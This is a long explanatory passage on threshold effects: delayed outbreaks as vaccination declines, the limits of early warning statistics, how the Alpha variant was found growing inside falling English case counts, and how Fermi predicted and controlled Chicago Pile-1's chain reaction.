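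Fewer imported infections postpone the outbreak but do not prevent it. With one arrival every ten days, infections reach 10,000 on day 183 instead of day 148. By then R is 1.37 and infections double every nine or ten days, whereas in the original example they doubled about every twelve days at the same size. Border controls that cut arrivals by 90 per cent would delay the outbreak by five weeks, but if nobody used those weeks to lower R, it would be harder to stop.

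### Waiting for a chain that takes off

When imported cases are rare, a smooth curve no longer describes what happens, because an outbreak begins only when one of those cases starts a chain of transmission that doesn't die out. Dibble and colleagues calculated how long that is likely to take.

They start the clock when R equals one. R then rises by b per year, which they call the sweep rate, and infections arrive from outside at a rate of a per year, the sparking rate. Each arrival starts a chain that dies out with a probability of about 1/Rᵖ. The exponent p describes how evenly people transmit the disease. It is 1 in the simplest model, about 0.5 when a few people cause most infections, and 2 when transmission is more even. The hazard, meaning the rate at which major outbreaks begin, is the arrival rate multiplied by the probability that a chain survives:

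hazard = a × (1 − 1/(1 + bt)ᵖ).

The hazard is zero when the threshold is crossed and rises from there. The accumulated hazard determines the probability that no major outbreak has started by time t, which for p = 1 is e^(−at) × (1 + bt)^(a/b).

Suppose one infected person arrives each year and R rises by 0.1 a year. The median wait for an outbreak is then about 4.2 years, by which time R is about 1.42. The outbreak has a one-in-ten chance of starting within 1.5 years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 8.4 years, by which time R would be above 1.84. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

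| Change to the example | Median wait | R at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years | 1.42 |
| Ten imports a year | 1.2 years | 1.12 |
| One import every ten years | 16.8 years | 2.68 |
| R rises by 0.2 a year | 3.1 years | 1.62 |
| A few people cause most infections (p = 0.5) | 6.0 years | 1.60 |

If R rises twice as fast, the wait for an outbreak shortens by only about a quarter, so R is higher when the outbreak begins. An isolated place can go many years without an outbreak while R climbs far past the threshold.

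Dibble and colleagues checked their formula against simulations of populations that started with 100 to 10,000 people. They ran each of 7,200 parameter combinations 1,000 times. An outbreak counted as major only if, among other conditions, at least 15 per cent of the population had recovered from the disease and at least 2.5 per cent had it at the same time. The formula generally matched the simulations. Where imports were frequent, the simulated delays tended to be longer than predicted, largely because the conditions for a major outbreak were strict.

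In the simulations, the wait depended mostly on how often infection arrived when imports were rare. By the time it arrived, R was usually high enough for the first chain of transmission to have a good chance of causing a large outbreak. When imports were frequent, the wait depended more on how fast R rose, and a series of small outbreaks was likely to come before the large one. For a given disease and population, longer waits led to larger outbreaks because R had kept rising.

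The same fall in vaccination can also produce different delays for different diseases. In these simulations, pertussis patients stay infectious for about 22 days and measles patients for about five. Other things being equal, a longer infectious period makes R rise faster, so Dibble and colleagues expect a steady decline in vaccination to cause earlier and larger outbreaks of pertussis than of measles.

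### Why going back to last year's conditions may not be enough

Dibble and colleagues warn that the natural response to an outbreak, reversing whatever changed just before it, may leave R above one, because R may have crossed that threshold years earlier.

Suppose a vaccine gives complete protection against a disease that would have an R of 15 if nobody were immune. R is then 15 times the unvaccinated share of the population, and it equals one when coverage is 93.3 per cent. If coverage falls by two thirds of a percentage point a year, R rises by 0.1 a year, as in the example above. At the median time of the outbreak, coverage is 90.5 per cent. A campaign that restored coverage to its level two years earlier, 91.9 per cent, would look like a clear improvement, but R would still be about 1.22.

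The mistake might go unnoticed for some time. A large outbreak leaves many people immune, which lowers R whatever the campaign achieves. The disease could stay away until enough susceptible children had been born, and meanwhile the lower target would seem to have worked.

The delay also makes the cause harder to find. Dibble and colleagues note that it can hide the statistical link between an outbreak and whatever made it possible. An investigator who compares outbreaks with vaccination rates in the same year may see only a weak connection, because the decisive fall in vaccination came several years before.

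### Why a long calm says little

Small clusters that die out occur on both sides of the threshold. In the simplest model, chains of infection that die out when R is above one have the same distribution of sizes as chains at 1/R. For example, chains that die out at an R of 1.25 average five cases, as do chains at an R of 0.8. Epidemiologists therefore can't tell which side of the threshold a disease is on from the sizes of small clusters alone, however many they measure.

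The only other evidence in such a record is that no chain has become a major outbreak. In the example with one import a year, if R passed one four years ago, there is still a 53 per cent chance that no major outbreak has started, whereas if R is still below one, a major outbreak is practically impossible. Four years without one therefore shift the odds from even to only about two to one in favour of R still being below one. If R did pass one four years ago, it is now 1.4, and the next import has a 29 per cent chance of starting a major outbreak.

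Years without an outbreak are weaker evidence of safety when R is rising than when it is constant. With a constant R, each quiet year tests the same conditions, so the evidence adds up. But when R is rising, most of the record comes from years when an outbreak was less likely than it is now. The decades before R crossed the threshold are no evidence about its value afterward, although people may remember them best.

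A correct warning can easily look wrong during this delay. If an epidemiologist announces on the day a disease crosses the threshold that major outbreaks have become possible, there is a one-in-two chance that none will have occurred four years later and a one-in-ten chance that none will have occurred after eight. Officials who judge warnings by whether an outbreak soon follows will learn to ignore this one while the danger grows. Small clusters can make this worse, since each may set off an alarm and then die out.

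A period without a large outbreak is a poor guide to where the threshold lies, so R has to be estimated from other evidence. Such a period is not in itself a reason to worry, because a disease with an R of 0.3 would also produce one.

### Looking for slower recovery

One proposed source of early warning is how quickly case numbers return to normal after a disturbance. Suppose travellers bring extra infections into a region where R is below one. If the recovery rate γ is 0.2 a day, half of the excess is gone after seven days when R is 0.5, after 35 days when R is 0.9, and after almost a year when R is 0.99. This slower return as R approaches one is called critical slowing down.

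Disturbances last longer near the threshold, so new ones arrive before the old ones have faded. Case numbers should then swing more widely (higher variance), and each count should more closely resemble the previous one (higher autocorrelation). An analyst could in principle track both statistics without modeling the disease or knowing why R is rising.

O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, used the rate of recovery to measure how far away the threshold is. They found that for many vaccine-preventable diseases, fluctuations in the number of infected people contain information about this distance, while fluctuations in the number of susceptible people generally do not, because births and deaths change that number slowly however easily the disease spreads.

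The method has had some success on past outbreaks. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies, of which 36 found significant signs of slowing before an outbreak began or ended. A combination of statistics could have given four years' notice of England's mumps outbreak in 2004, and hospital counts 6 to 24 months' notice of malaria's return in Kenya. Both diseases came back gradually, as the theory requires.

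The review also gives reasons for caution. The share of outbreaks detected ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. Only one study reported how often its method raised false alarms, and only ten reported how much warning their methods gave. In an analysis of pertussis in the US, the signals appeared in nearly all of the 37 states that had an outbreak, but also in 30 to 50 per cent of the 12 states that did not. Delecroix and colleagues add that studies with positive results are more likely to be published, so the method may look better than it is.

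Even a correct warning can be hard to use, because a signal that appears four years before an outbreak will look like a false alarm until the outbreak begins. Better reporting can also produce the same signal, since recorded cases rise when doctors report a larger share of actual cases.

The reliability of early warning signals also varied between waves of COVID-19. In *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, O'Brien and Clements (2021) combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness (a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are), using daily cases from 24 countries. The combination could predict some surges but, according to Delecroix and colleagues, missed about 62 per cent of first waves. These waves had little earlier data because, for a new pathogen, there is no record of fluctuations below the threshold to compare with.

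Data were plentiful before Europe's second COVID-19 wave, but most early warning indicators did not rise as expected. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek et al., 2022) examined ten indicators in 27 European countries. No more than three rose significantly in any country, and in many countries several fell. The first wave was still fading when R began to climb again, so the shrinking case numbers lowered the variance and other indicators.

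Dablander and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulations. When R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days between two waves, variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave as expected, but when it stayed there for only 50 days, both fell at first. Critical slowing down is therefore useful only if R changes slowly compared with the time infections need to settle.

### Tests that include populations with no outbreak

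Studies of past outbreaks are limited because they start from places where an outbreak is known to have happened. To test whether a signal predicts outbreaks, researchers also need data from populations that stayed below the threshold. They often summarize the comparison as the probability that the signal is stronger in a population heading for the threshold than in one that isn't. This probability is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

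*Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the first such comparison in a controlled experiment, using eight populations of water fleas and a gut parasite that can't establish itself in cold water. The researchers kept four populations at 10°C and warmed the other four by half a degree every fifteen days, which should have raised R past one on day 60. Every three days they added animals from infected stock to all eight, much like a steady supply of imported cases.

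In the first 60 days, variance rose significantly in two of the four warmed populations and in one of the four that stayed cold. The average level of infection rose significantly in one warmed population and one cold one. Results from only eight populations are weak evidence on their own, so Jarvis-Cross and colleagues also simulated 1,000 populations of each kind. Variance scored between 0.56 and 0.63 when they used complete counts. When they sampled twelve animals every third day, as in the experiment, its score fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

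The main problem was probably the small number of infected animals. No sample before day 60 contained more than five, so a change from none to one could produce an apparent trend. Larger samples might have revealed more, but small counts are normal when a disease is close to the threshold, which is when the method would be most useful.

Work on honeybees from November 2026 reached a similar result with much denser data. In mathematical models, a colony collapses when the death rate of its foragers passes a threshold of the same type as R = 1. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, asked separately whether slowing should occur, whether measurements can detect it, and whether detecting it helps to predict a collapse. Slowing occurs in the models, but in simulated one-year records no lasting trend reached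 statistical significance. In 27-year records, a significant trend took about 1,600 days to appear, far longer than a beekeeper could wait.

Proverbio and colleagues then examined ten real hives in northern Italy, where sensors had recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. Five colonies had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while five treated colonies survived. Average temperature was the best indicator, scoring 0.66, compared with 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. Variance and autocorrelation often rose over time, as theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy colonies.

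A rise in variance may not involve a threshold. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) showed in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* that the interaction between susceptible and infected people can make disturbances grow for a while before they fade, even when no threshold is near. They propose using this effect to anticipate peaks and troughs in infections. It could also cause false alarms for someone trying to tell whether R is about to pass one.

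Most tests measure whether fluctuations change before R reaches one. In *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026) also studied the delay between that crossing and the jump in infections. They simulated a disease whose R passes one after about two weeks, and selected the runs in which infections jumped only later. They compared the period before the crossing with an equally long period before the jump. In the version with small random disturbances proportional to the number of people infected, the variance of reported infections rose before the crossing in 26 per cent of the selected runs, and before the jump in all of them.

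This suggests that variance could help during the second quiet period. But the good result depends on the kind of disturbance. If disturbances are proportional to the number of infected people, variance rises whenever infections do, and may add little to an ordinary case count. With small disturbances of a fixed size, the score for variance fell to about 0.71. Autocorrelation was a weaker signal for reported infections, and statistics based on simulated social-media posts were mostly close to chance. When the randomness came from individual events such as infections and recoveries, about 70 per cent of the jumps in reported infections came before R reached one, so there was often no delay to use.

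Dibble and colleagues suggest a more modest forecast, which gives the probability of a major outbreak over time instead of predicting that one is coming. It requires estimates of how fast R is rising and how often infection arrives from outside. They hoped to estimate the rise in R from critical slowing down, which now looks doubtful, but for a vaccine-preventable disease, vaccination records are a more direct source. In the example with one import a year, the forecast would be 5 per cent for the first year after R crosses the threshold. If no outbreak had occurred after four years, it would be 27 per cent for the fifth.

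## The Alpha variant in England: growth hidden inside a falling total

In the autumn of 2020, a new strain of the coronavirus spread in England for about eleven weeks before anyone recognised it. Testing reached far more people than in the first American wave, and British laboratories sequenced about 50,000 viral genomes from samples taken between October and early December. But older strains still caused most cases, and a national lockdown was reducing their spread, so total cases fell while the new strain grew.

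A draft government paper in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence, *New variant SRS-CoV-2* (2020), dates the first known sample of the Alpha strain (B.1.1.7) to 20 September in Swale, Kent, and the next to the following day in Bromley, London. England's second national lockdown ran from 5 November to 1 December. In *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found that during the lockdown, Alpha was growing while the other strains were shrinking in 246 of 315 local authorities.

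Volz, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, estimated that R during the lockdown averaged 1.45 for Alpha and 0.92 for the other strains. The estimate for Alpha ranges from 0.91 to 1.89, and one of their analyses of the virus's family tree suggests that Alpha only held steady in November. The size of the gap between the strains is also uncertain, but Alpha spread more easily in all their analyses.

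### Two strains in one total

Suppose an old strain causes 10,000 cases a day and declines by 2 per cent a day, while a new one causes 50 cases a day and grows by 5 per cent a day. The table shows daily cases of both, assuming continuous compounding.

| Day | Old strain | New strain | Total | New strain's share | Logarithm of new ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 10,050 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
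| 20 | 6,703 | 136 | 6,839 | 2% | −3.9 |
| 40 | 4,493 | 369 | 4,863 | 8% | −2.5 |
| 60 | 3,012 | 1,004 | 4,016 | 25% | −1.1 |
| 80 | 2,019 | 2,730 | 4,749 | 57% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1,353 | 7,421 | 8,774 | 85% | 1.7 |

The total keeps falling for about 63 days. By then the new strain has grown about 23-fold and makes up 29 per cent of cases. The total takes only another 41 days to return to its starting level, by which time it is growing by 4 per cent a day.

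The turning point follows a simple rule. Let a be the daily rate at which the old strain declines, b the rate at which the new one grows, and s the new strain's share of cases. The growth rate of the total is the average of the two rates, weighted by share:

growth of the total = s × b − (1 − s) × a.

This equals zero when s = a / (a + b), which is the old strain's rate of decline divided by the sum of the two rates. In the example, that is 0.02 / 0.07, or 29 per cent. If restrictions made the old strain decline by 5 per cent a day and the new one still grew by 5 per cent, the total would keep falling until the new strain caused half of all cases.

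With a generation time of 6.5 days, the R values that Volz and colleagues estimated for the lockdown imply that Alpha cases grew by 5.7 per cent a day while cases of the other strains fell by 1.3 per cent a day. At those rates, total cases in an area would start to rise once Alpha's share passed about 18 per cent.

The total does show a faint warning sign before it starts to rise. In the example, its decline slows from 2 per cent a day to 1.5 per cent by day 40. But people tiring of the lockdown would also slow the decline.

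### Following the ratio

The ratio of new to old cases starts at 0.005 and grows at the sum of the two rates, 7 per cent a day. Its logarithm therefore rises in a straight line:

ln(new / old) = ln(0.005) + (a + b) × t.

The value in the last column of the table rises by 1.4 every twenty days. Its slope is the same before and after day 63, so an analyst who plots it can see the variant growing before the total starts to rise.

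The more cases laboratories sequence, the sooner they can distinguish the slope from chance. If they sequence 5 per cent of cases, they find about 21 genomes of the new strain in the first week and 42 in the third. Over those two weeks, the ratio of the new strain to the old rises 2.7-fold, a change of more than three standard errors. Even if sequencing takes three weeks, the laboratories have this result on day 42, three weeks before total cases start to rise.

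The ratio also cancels out whatever affects both strains equally. If the number of tests doubles, both counts double. If people start meeting more often, both strains grow faster, and the slope hardly changes.

But the slope gives only the difference between the two growth rates. The slope would also be 0.07 if both strains were dying out, the old one declining by 8 per cent a day and the new one by 1 per cent. To find the new strain's own growth rate, we can multiply the slope by the old strain's share and add the growth rate of the total. On day 20 this gives 0.98 × 0.07 − 0.0186, or 5 per cent a day. The new strain is therefore above the threshold, and an analyst with good data could know this six weeks before the total starts to rise.

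All this requires telling the two components apart, which is much easier for viruses with different genomes than for the contributions of AI and people to research. The samples must also be representative. If laboratories start to sequence more cases from a place where a new strain is common, its national share rises even if the strain isn't spreading any faster. After officials announced the findings on Alpha, the statistician Sheila Bird complained in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PHE's technical briefing document on the novel SARS-COV-2 variant* (2020) that she could not make sense of the figures, which came without the dates of the swabs or the proportion that each region had sent for sequencing.

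### How investigators found Alpha

Public Health England, the national health agency, investigated Kent because cases there were rising when they should have been falling. On 8 December, its scientists and their academic partners examined the county's viral genomes. *Expanding cluster of a SARS-COV-2 variant in Kent and London* (Chand, Myers and colleagues, 2020), a memo written two days later, reports that only 255 of 6,130 Kent cases had been sequenced. These included 117 closely related viruses from 10 to 18 November, or 46 per cent of the sequenced cases. If that is close to Alpha's true share in Kent, the county was well past the 18 per cent at which total cases start to rise.

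The Kent viruses belonged to a national group of 962, mostly from Kent and north-east London. The group had 23 distinctive mutations, about as many as the virus normally picks up in a year. Chand and colleagues excluded hospital samples, corrected for uneven sequencing between areas, and plotted the logarithm of the ratio of viruses with one of these mutations to viruses without it. From the slope in mid-November, they estimated that the new strain's weekly growth was 60 per cent greater than that of other strains in the region (range 30 to 89 per cent).

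Ministers learned of the strain on 11 December. Two days later, officials knew of 1,108 cases. Laboratories had sequenced only a proportion of cases, so the draft government paper scales this number up and estimates that at least 10,000 people had already caught the strain.

Sequencing covered few cases and its results arrived two to three weeks late, but a PCR test used by three large laboratories happened to offer a faster way to detect Alpha. The test looks for three of the virus's genes. Alpha lacks six letters of one of them, the S gene, where the test's probe should attach, so its samples came back positive for two genes and negative for the third. Public Health England's technical briefing of 21 December, reproduced in GeneMedi's *Investigation of novel SARS-COV-2 variant*, reports that more than 99 per cent of sequenced samples with this result had the deletion.

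Other strains had the same deletion, so a missing S gene result was a poor marker for Alpha at first. According to the briefing, Alpha accounted for 5 per cent of sequences with the deletion in the week of 12 October, 54 per cent in the week of 2 November, and 96 per cent in the week of 30 November. Volz and colleagues used genomes to estimate how many of the PCR results in each area and week were Alpha. They had S gene results for 35 per cent of positive community tests between 26 November and 13 December. By 13 December, Alpha's estimated share ranged from 15 per cent in Yorkshire and the Humber to 85 per cent in the South East.

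The genomes might have revealed Alpha sooner. Laboratories sequenced the first sample in early October, according to *Covid-19*, a December explainer in The BMJ. Of the cases that Chand and colleagues traced, 4 dated from September and 79 from October. With a three-week delay, those genomes would have been ready by about 21 November. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) later compared Alpha with 307 other British lineages and found that none had grown as fast relative to its competitors in its first 31 days. A routine ranking of strains by growth could therefore have put Alpha near the top before the lockdown ended, although it would have relied on only about eighty Alpha genomes.

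### Strains that rise by chance or through travel

A ranking of this kind also produces false alarms. If analysts follow 300 strains and flag every rise that chance alone would produce one time in a hundred, they should expect about three flags even when no strain has an advantage. One crowded event can multiply a rare strain many times.

Travel can make a strain rise for longer. A strain called B.1.177 appeared in Spain in June 2020, and holidaymakers carried it across Europe. Vöhringer and colleagues found that its share in England grew from about 25 per cent at the start of September to 65 per cent at the end of October. The logarithm of its ratio to other strains therefore rose by an average of 0.03 a day, which would look like a moderate advantage.

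Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe*, tested whether travel alone could explain the rise of B.1.177. They combined the number of travellers returning from each Spanish province with local infection rates, and assumed that B.1.177 spread no faster than other strains once it arrived. The model predicted a rise in July and August and a plateau afterwards, as happened in many countries. It underestimated the variant's final share, by as much as elevenfold in some places, probably because travellers caught the virus more often than the provincial averages implied. Germany recorded 2.2 times as many infections from Spain as the model predicted.

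Travel may explain only part of B.1.177's rise. The variant kept gaining on some older strains in England until January, and *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England* gives it a transmission advantage of 14 per cent. A small advantage is hard to distinguish from repeated imports while both are raising a variant's share.

Alpha was a clearer case. It rose within Britain when infections were already common, and imports change a strain's share quickly only where cases are few. Twenty infected travellers matter in a town with 50 cases but hardly in one with 5,000. Alpha might still have spread faster because it happened to start in places where people mixed more. Davies and colleagues checked this against phone-location data and contact surveys, and found no substantial difference in behaviour between regions with high and low shares of Alpha. The same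 pattern of growth appeared later in other English regions, which a single lucky start would not explain.

Alternatively, Alpha might have had the same R as other strains but a shorter generation time. It would then grow faster wherever R was above one and decline faster wherever R was below one. Volz and colleagues used the PCR marker to compare week-to-week changes in 42 areas over four weeks.

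| Number of area-weeks | Alpha cases rose | Alpha cases did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Other cases rose | 34 | 1 |
| Other cases did not rise | 97 | 36 |

A shorter generation time changes the speed of growth but not its direction, so it cannot explain the 97 cases in which Alpha rose while the others did not. Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion from data for late December, when strict restrictions should have reduced Alpha's share if a shorter generation time had been its only advantage.

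Evidence from outside Britain made coincidence even less likely. Davies and colleagues estimated that Alpha's R was 55 per cent higher than that of other strains in Denmark, 74 per cent higher in Switzerland and 59 per cent higher in the United States. A study of 5,241 Danish households, *Increased transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 by age and viral load*, measured spread within homes instead of relying on Alpha's share of cases. When the first person to fall ill had Alpha, 38 per cent of the rest of the household caught the virus, compared with 27 per cent for other strains.

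### The size of the advantage and the winter wave

It was clearer that Alpha had an advantage than how large it was. From British genomes, Davies and colleagues estimated that Alpha's growth rate was 0.104 a day higher than that of B.1.177, so the ratio of Alpha to B.1.177 doubled in less than a week. With a generation time of 5.5 days, Alpha's R would be 77 per cent higher. Their estimates ranged from 43 to 90 per cent across methods, and the final version of the paper by Volz and colleagues gives 50 to 100 per cent. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* found only 35 per cent.

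Cases imported from Greater London inflated some early estimates of how fast Alpha was spreading within other areas. Kraemer, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Spatiotemporal invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 emergence*, used phone data and genomes to estimate that the number of Alpha cases leaving Greater London rose from fewer than 600 a week to more than 12,000 a week in early December.

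Even a 50 per cent advantage made the November restrictions too weak to stop Alpha growing. Bringing Alpha's R below one would have required pushing R for the older strains below 0.67, and the lockdown had achieved 0.92. The government tightened restrictions in London and the South East on 20 December. Daily cases in England peaked at 72,088 on 29 December, and on 4 January the government announced a third national lockdown, this time with schools closed to most pupils. During that lockdown, Alpha and the other strains both declined in 93 per cent of local authorities.

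Daily deaths in the UK peaked at 1,820 on 20 January (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the threat from Alpha "entirely foreseeable" and criticises all four UK governments for waiting to act until infections were critical. Better tracking of strains might have saved two or three of the eleven weeks before 8 December. Almost four more weeks passed between the discovery in Kent and the announcement of the third lockdown, and a faster laboratory would not have shortened that delay.

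The Delta variant repeated this pattern within months. First detected in India, it appeared in English samples in March 2021 and grew in April and May while Alpha declined. Vöhringer and colleagues estimated that its growth per generation was about 59 per cent higher than Alpha's. By 26 June it made up 98 per cent of sequenced samples.

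## Chicago Pile-1: a threshold that was measured before it was crossed

In the epidemics described so far, nobody knew that R had passed one until infections had been growing for weeks or longer. On 2 December 1942, physicists at the University of Chicago deliberately pushed R past one, having predicted where the threshold lay. They had stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium into a structure about six metres high, now known as Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a disused football stadium. That afternoon it sustained the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the experiment, had told his colleagues in advance what the instruments would show.

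### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, some are absorbed by other atoms without splitting them, and some split more uranium. Physicists call the reproduction number for neutrons the multiplication factor, k.

k depends on materials and size. Purer graphite and uranium absorb fewer neutrons, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. The physicists could therefore raise k gradually by adding layers, provided the materials were good enough for k to exceed one in a very large pile.

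The team first tested the materials in small piles, placing a neutron source at the base and measuring how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. A slower fall means a higher k. A test pile at Columbia University in 1941 had given a k of 0.87 for a structure of unlimited size, so no amount of that material would have sustained a reaction. By late 1942 the best combinations gave a k between 1.03 and 1.07. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), a booklet based on participants' accounts, the team built thirty of these subcritical piles before Chicago Pile-1.

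### Predicting the critical layer

Uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit, so a pile always contains a few neutrons. Below the threshold, these neutrons act like imported cases in an epidemic, and their number settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). This level is hard to extrapolate because it rises without limit as k approaches one. Its reciprocal is easier to extrapolate because it falls to zero at the threshold.

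*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), Fermi's wartime report on the pile, describes how the team applied this. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre. Neutrons made the foil radioactive, and its activity the next morning showed how many neutrons there had been. If k for the materials were exactly one, this count would still grow with the square of the pile's effective radius. Fermi therefore divided the square of the radius by the count, which would give a constant result if k were one. The result fell steadily as the pile grew.

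The table gives some of Fermi's readings. The last column gives the layer at which a straight line through each reading and the previous one in his full list reaches zero.

| Layers built | Foil counts per minute | Radius squared ÷ count | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 51 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

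The early predictions of the critical layer were too low because the curve flattens as it approaches zero. The error was safe because anyone relying on these predictions would have become careful too soon. Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer.

The same approach would be much harder with a disease, because travellers bring in infections irregularly, whereas the supply of spontaneous neutrons was steady. The neutron counts were also so large that chance alone changes a reading of 12,400 by only about one per cent. The water flea experiment had far too few infected animals for that precision.

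Well before the 56th layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and took them out once a day to measure. They finished the 57th layer on the evening of 1 December. With all the cadmium removed, k would be about 1.0006.

### The run, and a check on its arithmetic

The next morning, George Weil began to pull out the last control rod in steps while Fermi watched the counters. After each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi had marked the predicted level on the chart beforehand, and Albert Wattenberg, one of the physicists, recalled in *Time* that the count always settled there.

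The waiting was necessary because the neutron count climbs slowly at first whether the pile is just below the threshold or just above it. Below the threshold the count eventually levels off, but only after a long time. Fermi therefore calculated the proportional rate of increase over successive minutes. If that rate declined, the pile was still subcritical, and if it stayed constant, the reaction was sustaining itself.

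In the afternoon Fermi asked Weil to pull the control rod out another foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the project in Chicago, that this time the neutron count would not level off. The count kept rising, and after a few minutes with his slide rule Fermi announced that the curve was exponential.

In a popular account, the pile's activity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and reached about 16,000 times its starting level. This version appears in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which uses the pile as an analogy for AI. The arithmetic is right, since fourteen doublings give a factor of 16,384, but both the doubling time and the duration are doubtful.

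Fermi wrote that the intensity doubled about every minute with the cadmium fully out, and he gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. If he meant the time to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), as physicists usually do, the doubling time was about 1.4 minutes. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, defines the relaxation time as the time to double, which may be where the two-minute figure came from. *The First Reactor* has the reaction running from 3:25 to 3:53, but a footnote gives 3:36 as the official starting time, which would shorten the run to 17 minutes. Some other accounts say the pile ran for less than five minutes.

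These differences matter a great deal because the growth is exponential. Doubling every two minutes for 17 minutes gives about 360-fold growth, while doubling every minute for 28 minutes gives about 270 million-fold growth.

The final power provides an independent check on how much the reaction grew. The run ended at about half a watt, which by Fermi's conversion corresponds to 2.2 million foil counts per minute, about 175 times the reading at layer 54. Before the last withdrawal, the pile had three more layers and most of the rod was already out, so the count was probably at least as high as at layer 54. The reaction therefore probably grew by a few hundredfold at most after it crossed the threshold. A 16,000-fold rise would have had to start at about 130 counts per minute, the level when the pile had 24 layers. Such a rise is plausible only if measured from a time when much more cadmium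 was inside.

Half a watt is too little to notice without instruments. "No fuses burned, no lights flashed," Fermi later said, according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. But everyone on the balcony could hear the counters, so they knew the pile was already well into its second quiet period.

### Why the growth was slow enough to control

Nearly all the neutrons from a split nucleus appear immediately. Physicists call these prompt neutrons, and nuceng.ca's *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a reactor textbook, gives them a lifetime of about a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, a pile with a k of 1.0006 would double its activity roughly every second.

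A small share of neutrons comes later, from radioactive fragments of the split nuclei. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training handbook, uses a share of 0.65 per cent and a delay of 12.5 seconds. Multiplying the two gives 0.081 seconds, which adds to the average generation time and lengthens it about eightyfold, from 0.001 to 0.082 seconds.

At a k of 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a reproduction number of about 0.994. This is subcritical, so a chain of them averages about 170 neutrons before it ends. The reaction continues only because some of the fissions they cause leave fragments that release another neutron seconds later, so it can't grow until those delayed neutrons arrive.

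Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, a state called prompt critical. The table shows what happens on either side of this second threshold in the simplest model, which assumes a single average delay and a prompt lifetime of a thousandth of a second.

| k | Doubling time | Doubling time if all neutrons were prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 86 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
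| 1.003 | 11 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 1.005 | 3 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 1 second | 0.11 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.19 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The 86 seconds in the first row is close to what Fermi observed. Real delays vary from a few seconds to more than a minute, and this variation speeds up growth, as Wallinga and Lipsitch showed for infections.

Between the first row and the last, k rises by less than one per cent, but the doubling time falls about 450-fold. Most of this fall comes from the shorter generation time, and the rest comes from k's larger excess over one. At a k of 1.0006, the doubling time is 86 seconds with delayed neutrons and would be about one second without them.

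Suppose observers notice the growth at about 0.003 watts, the level of the layer-54 reading, and have to act before the power reaches 200 watts. The team ran the pile at 200 watts ten days later and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. The power must double about 16 times between those levels, which gives the observers a lead time of 23 minutes at a k of 1.0006 and three seconds at 1.01.

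The emergency rods took about two seconds to drop into the pile. In that time, the pile's activity would grow by less than 2 per cent at a k of 1.0006, but more than a thousandfold at 1.01. Growth is faster still in reactors with shorter prompt lifetimes. In a training example from the International Atomic Energy Agency, power would rise by a factor of 2 × 10⁸⁶ in one second without delayed neutrons, though in practice the reactor would destroy itself before reaching that level. *CANDU Fundamentals* attributes the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor to a rapid prompt-critical rise in power.

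The Chicago physicists knew about this margin before they built the pile. In an experiment reported in May 1942, Snell, Nedzel and Ibser bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons, switched off the source, and filmed the dials of a counter as neutrons kept arriving. They found that about 1 per cent of neutrons were delayed, with an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points (quoted in the Smyth Report's *Appendix 1. Methods of Observing Fast Particles from Nuclear Reactions*, Nuclear Weapon Archive). This was higher than the modern value, so they overestimated the margin, but the pile's excess of 0.0006 was still less than a tenth of the true one.

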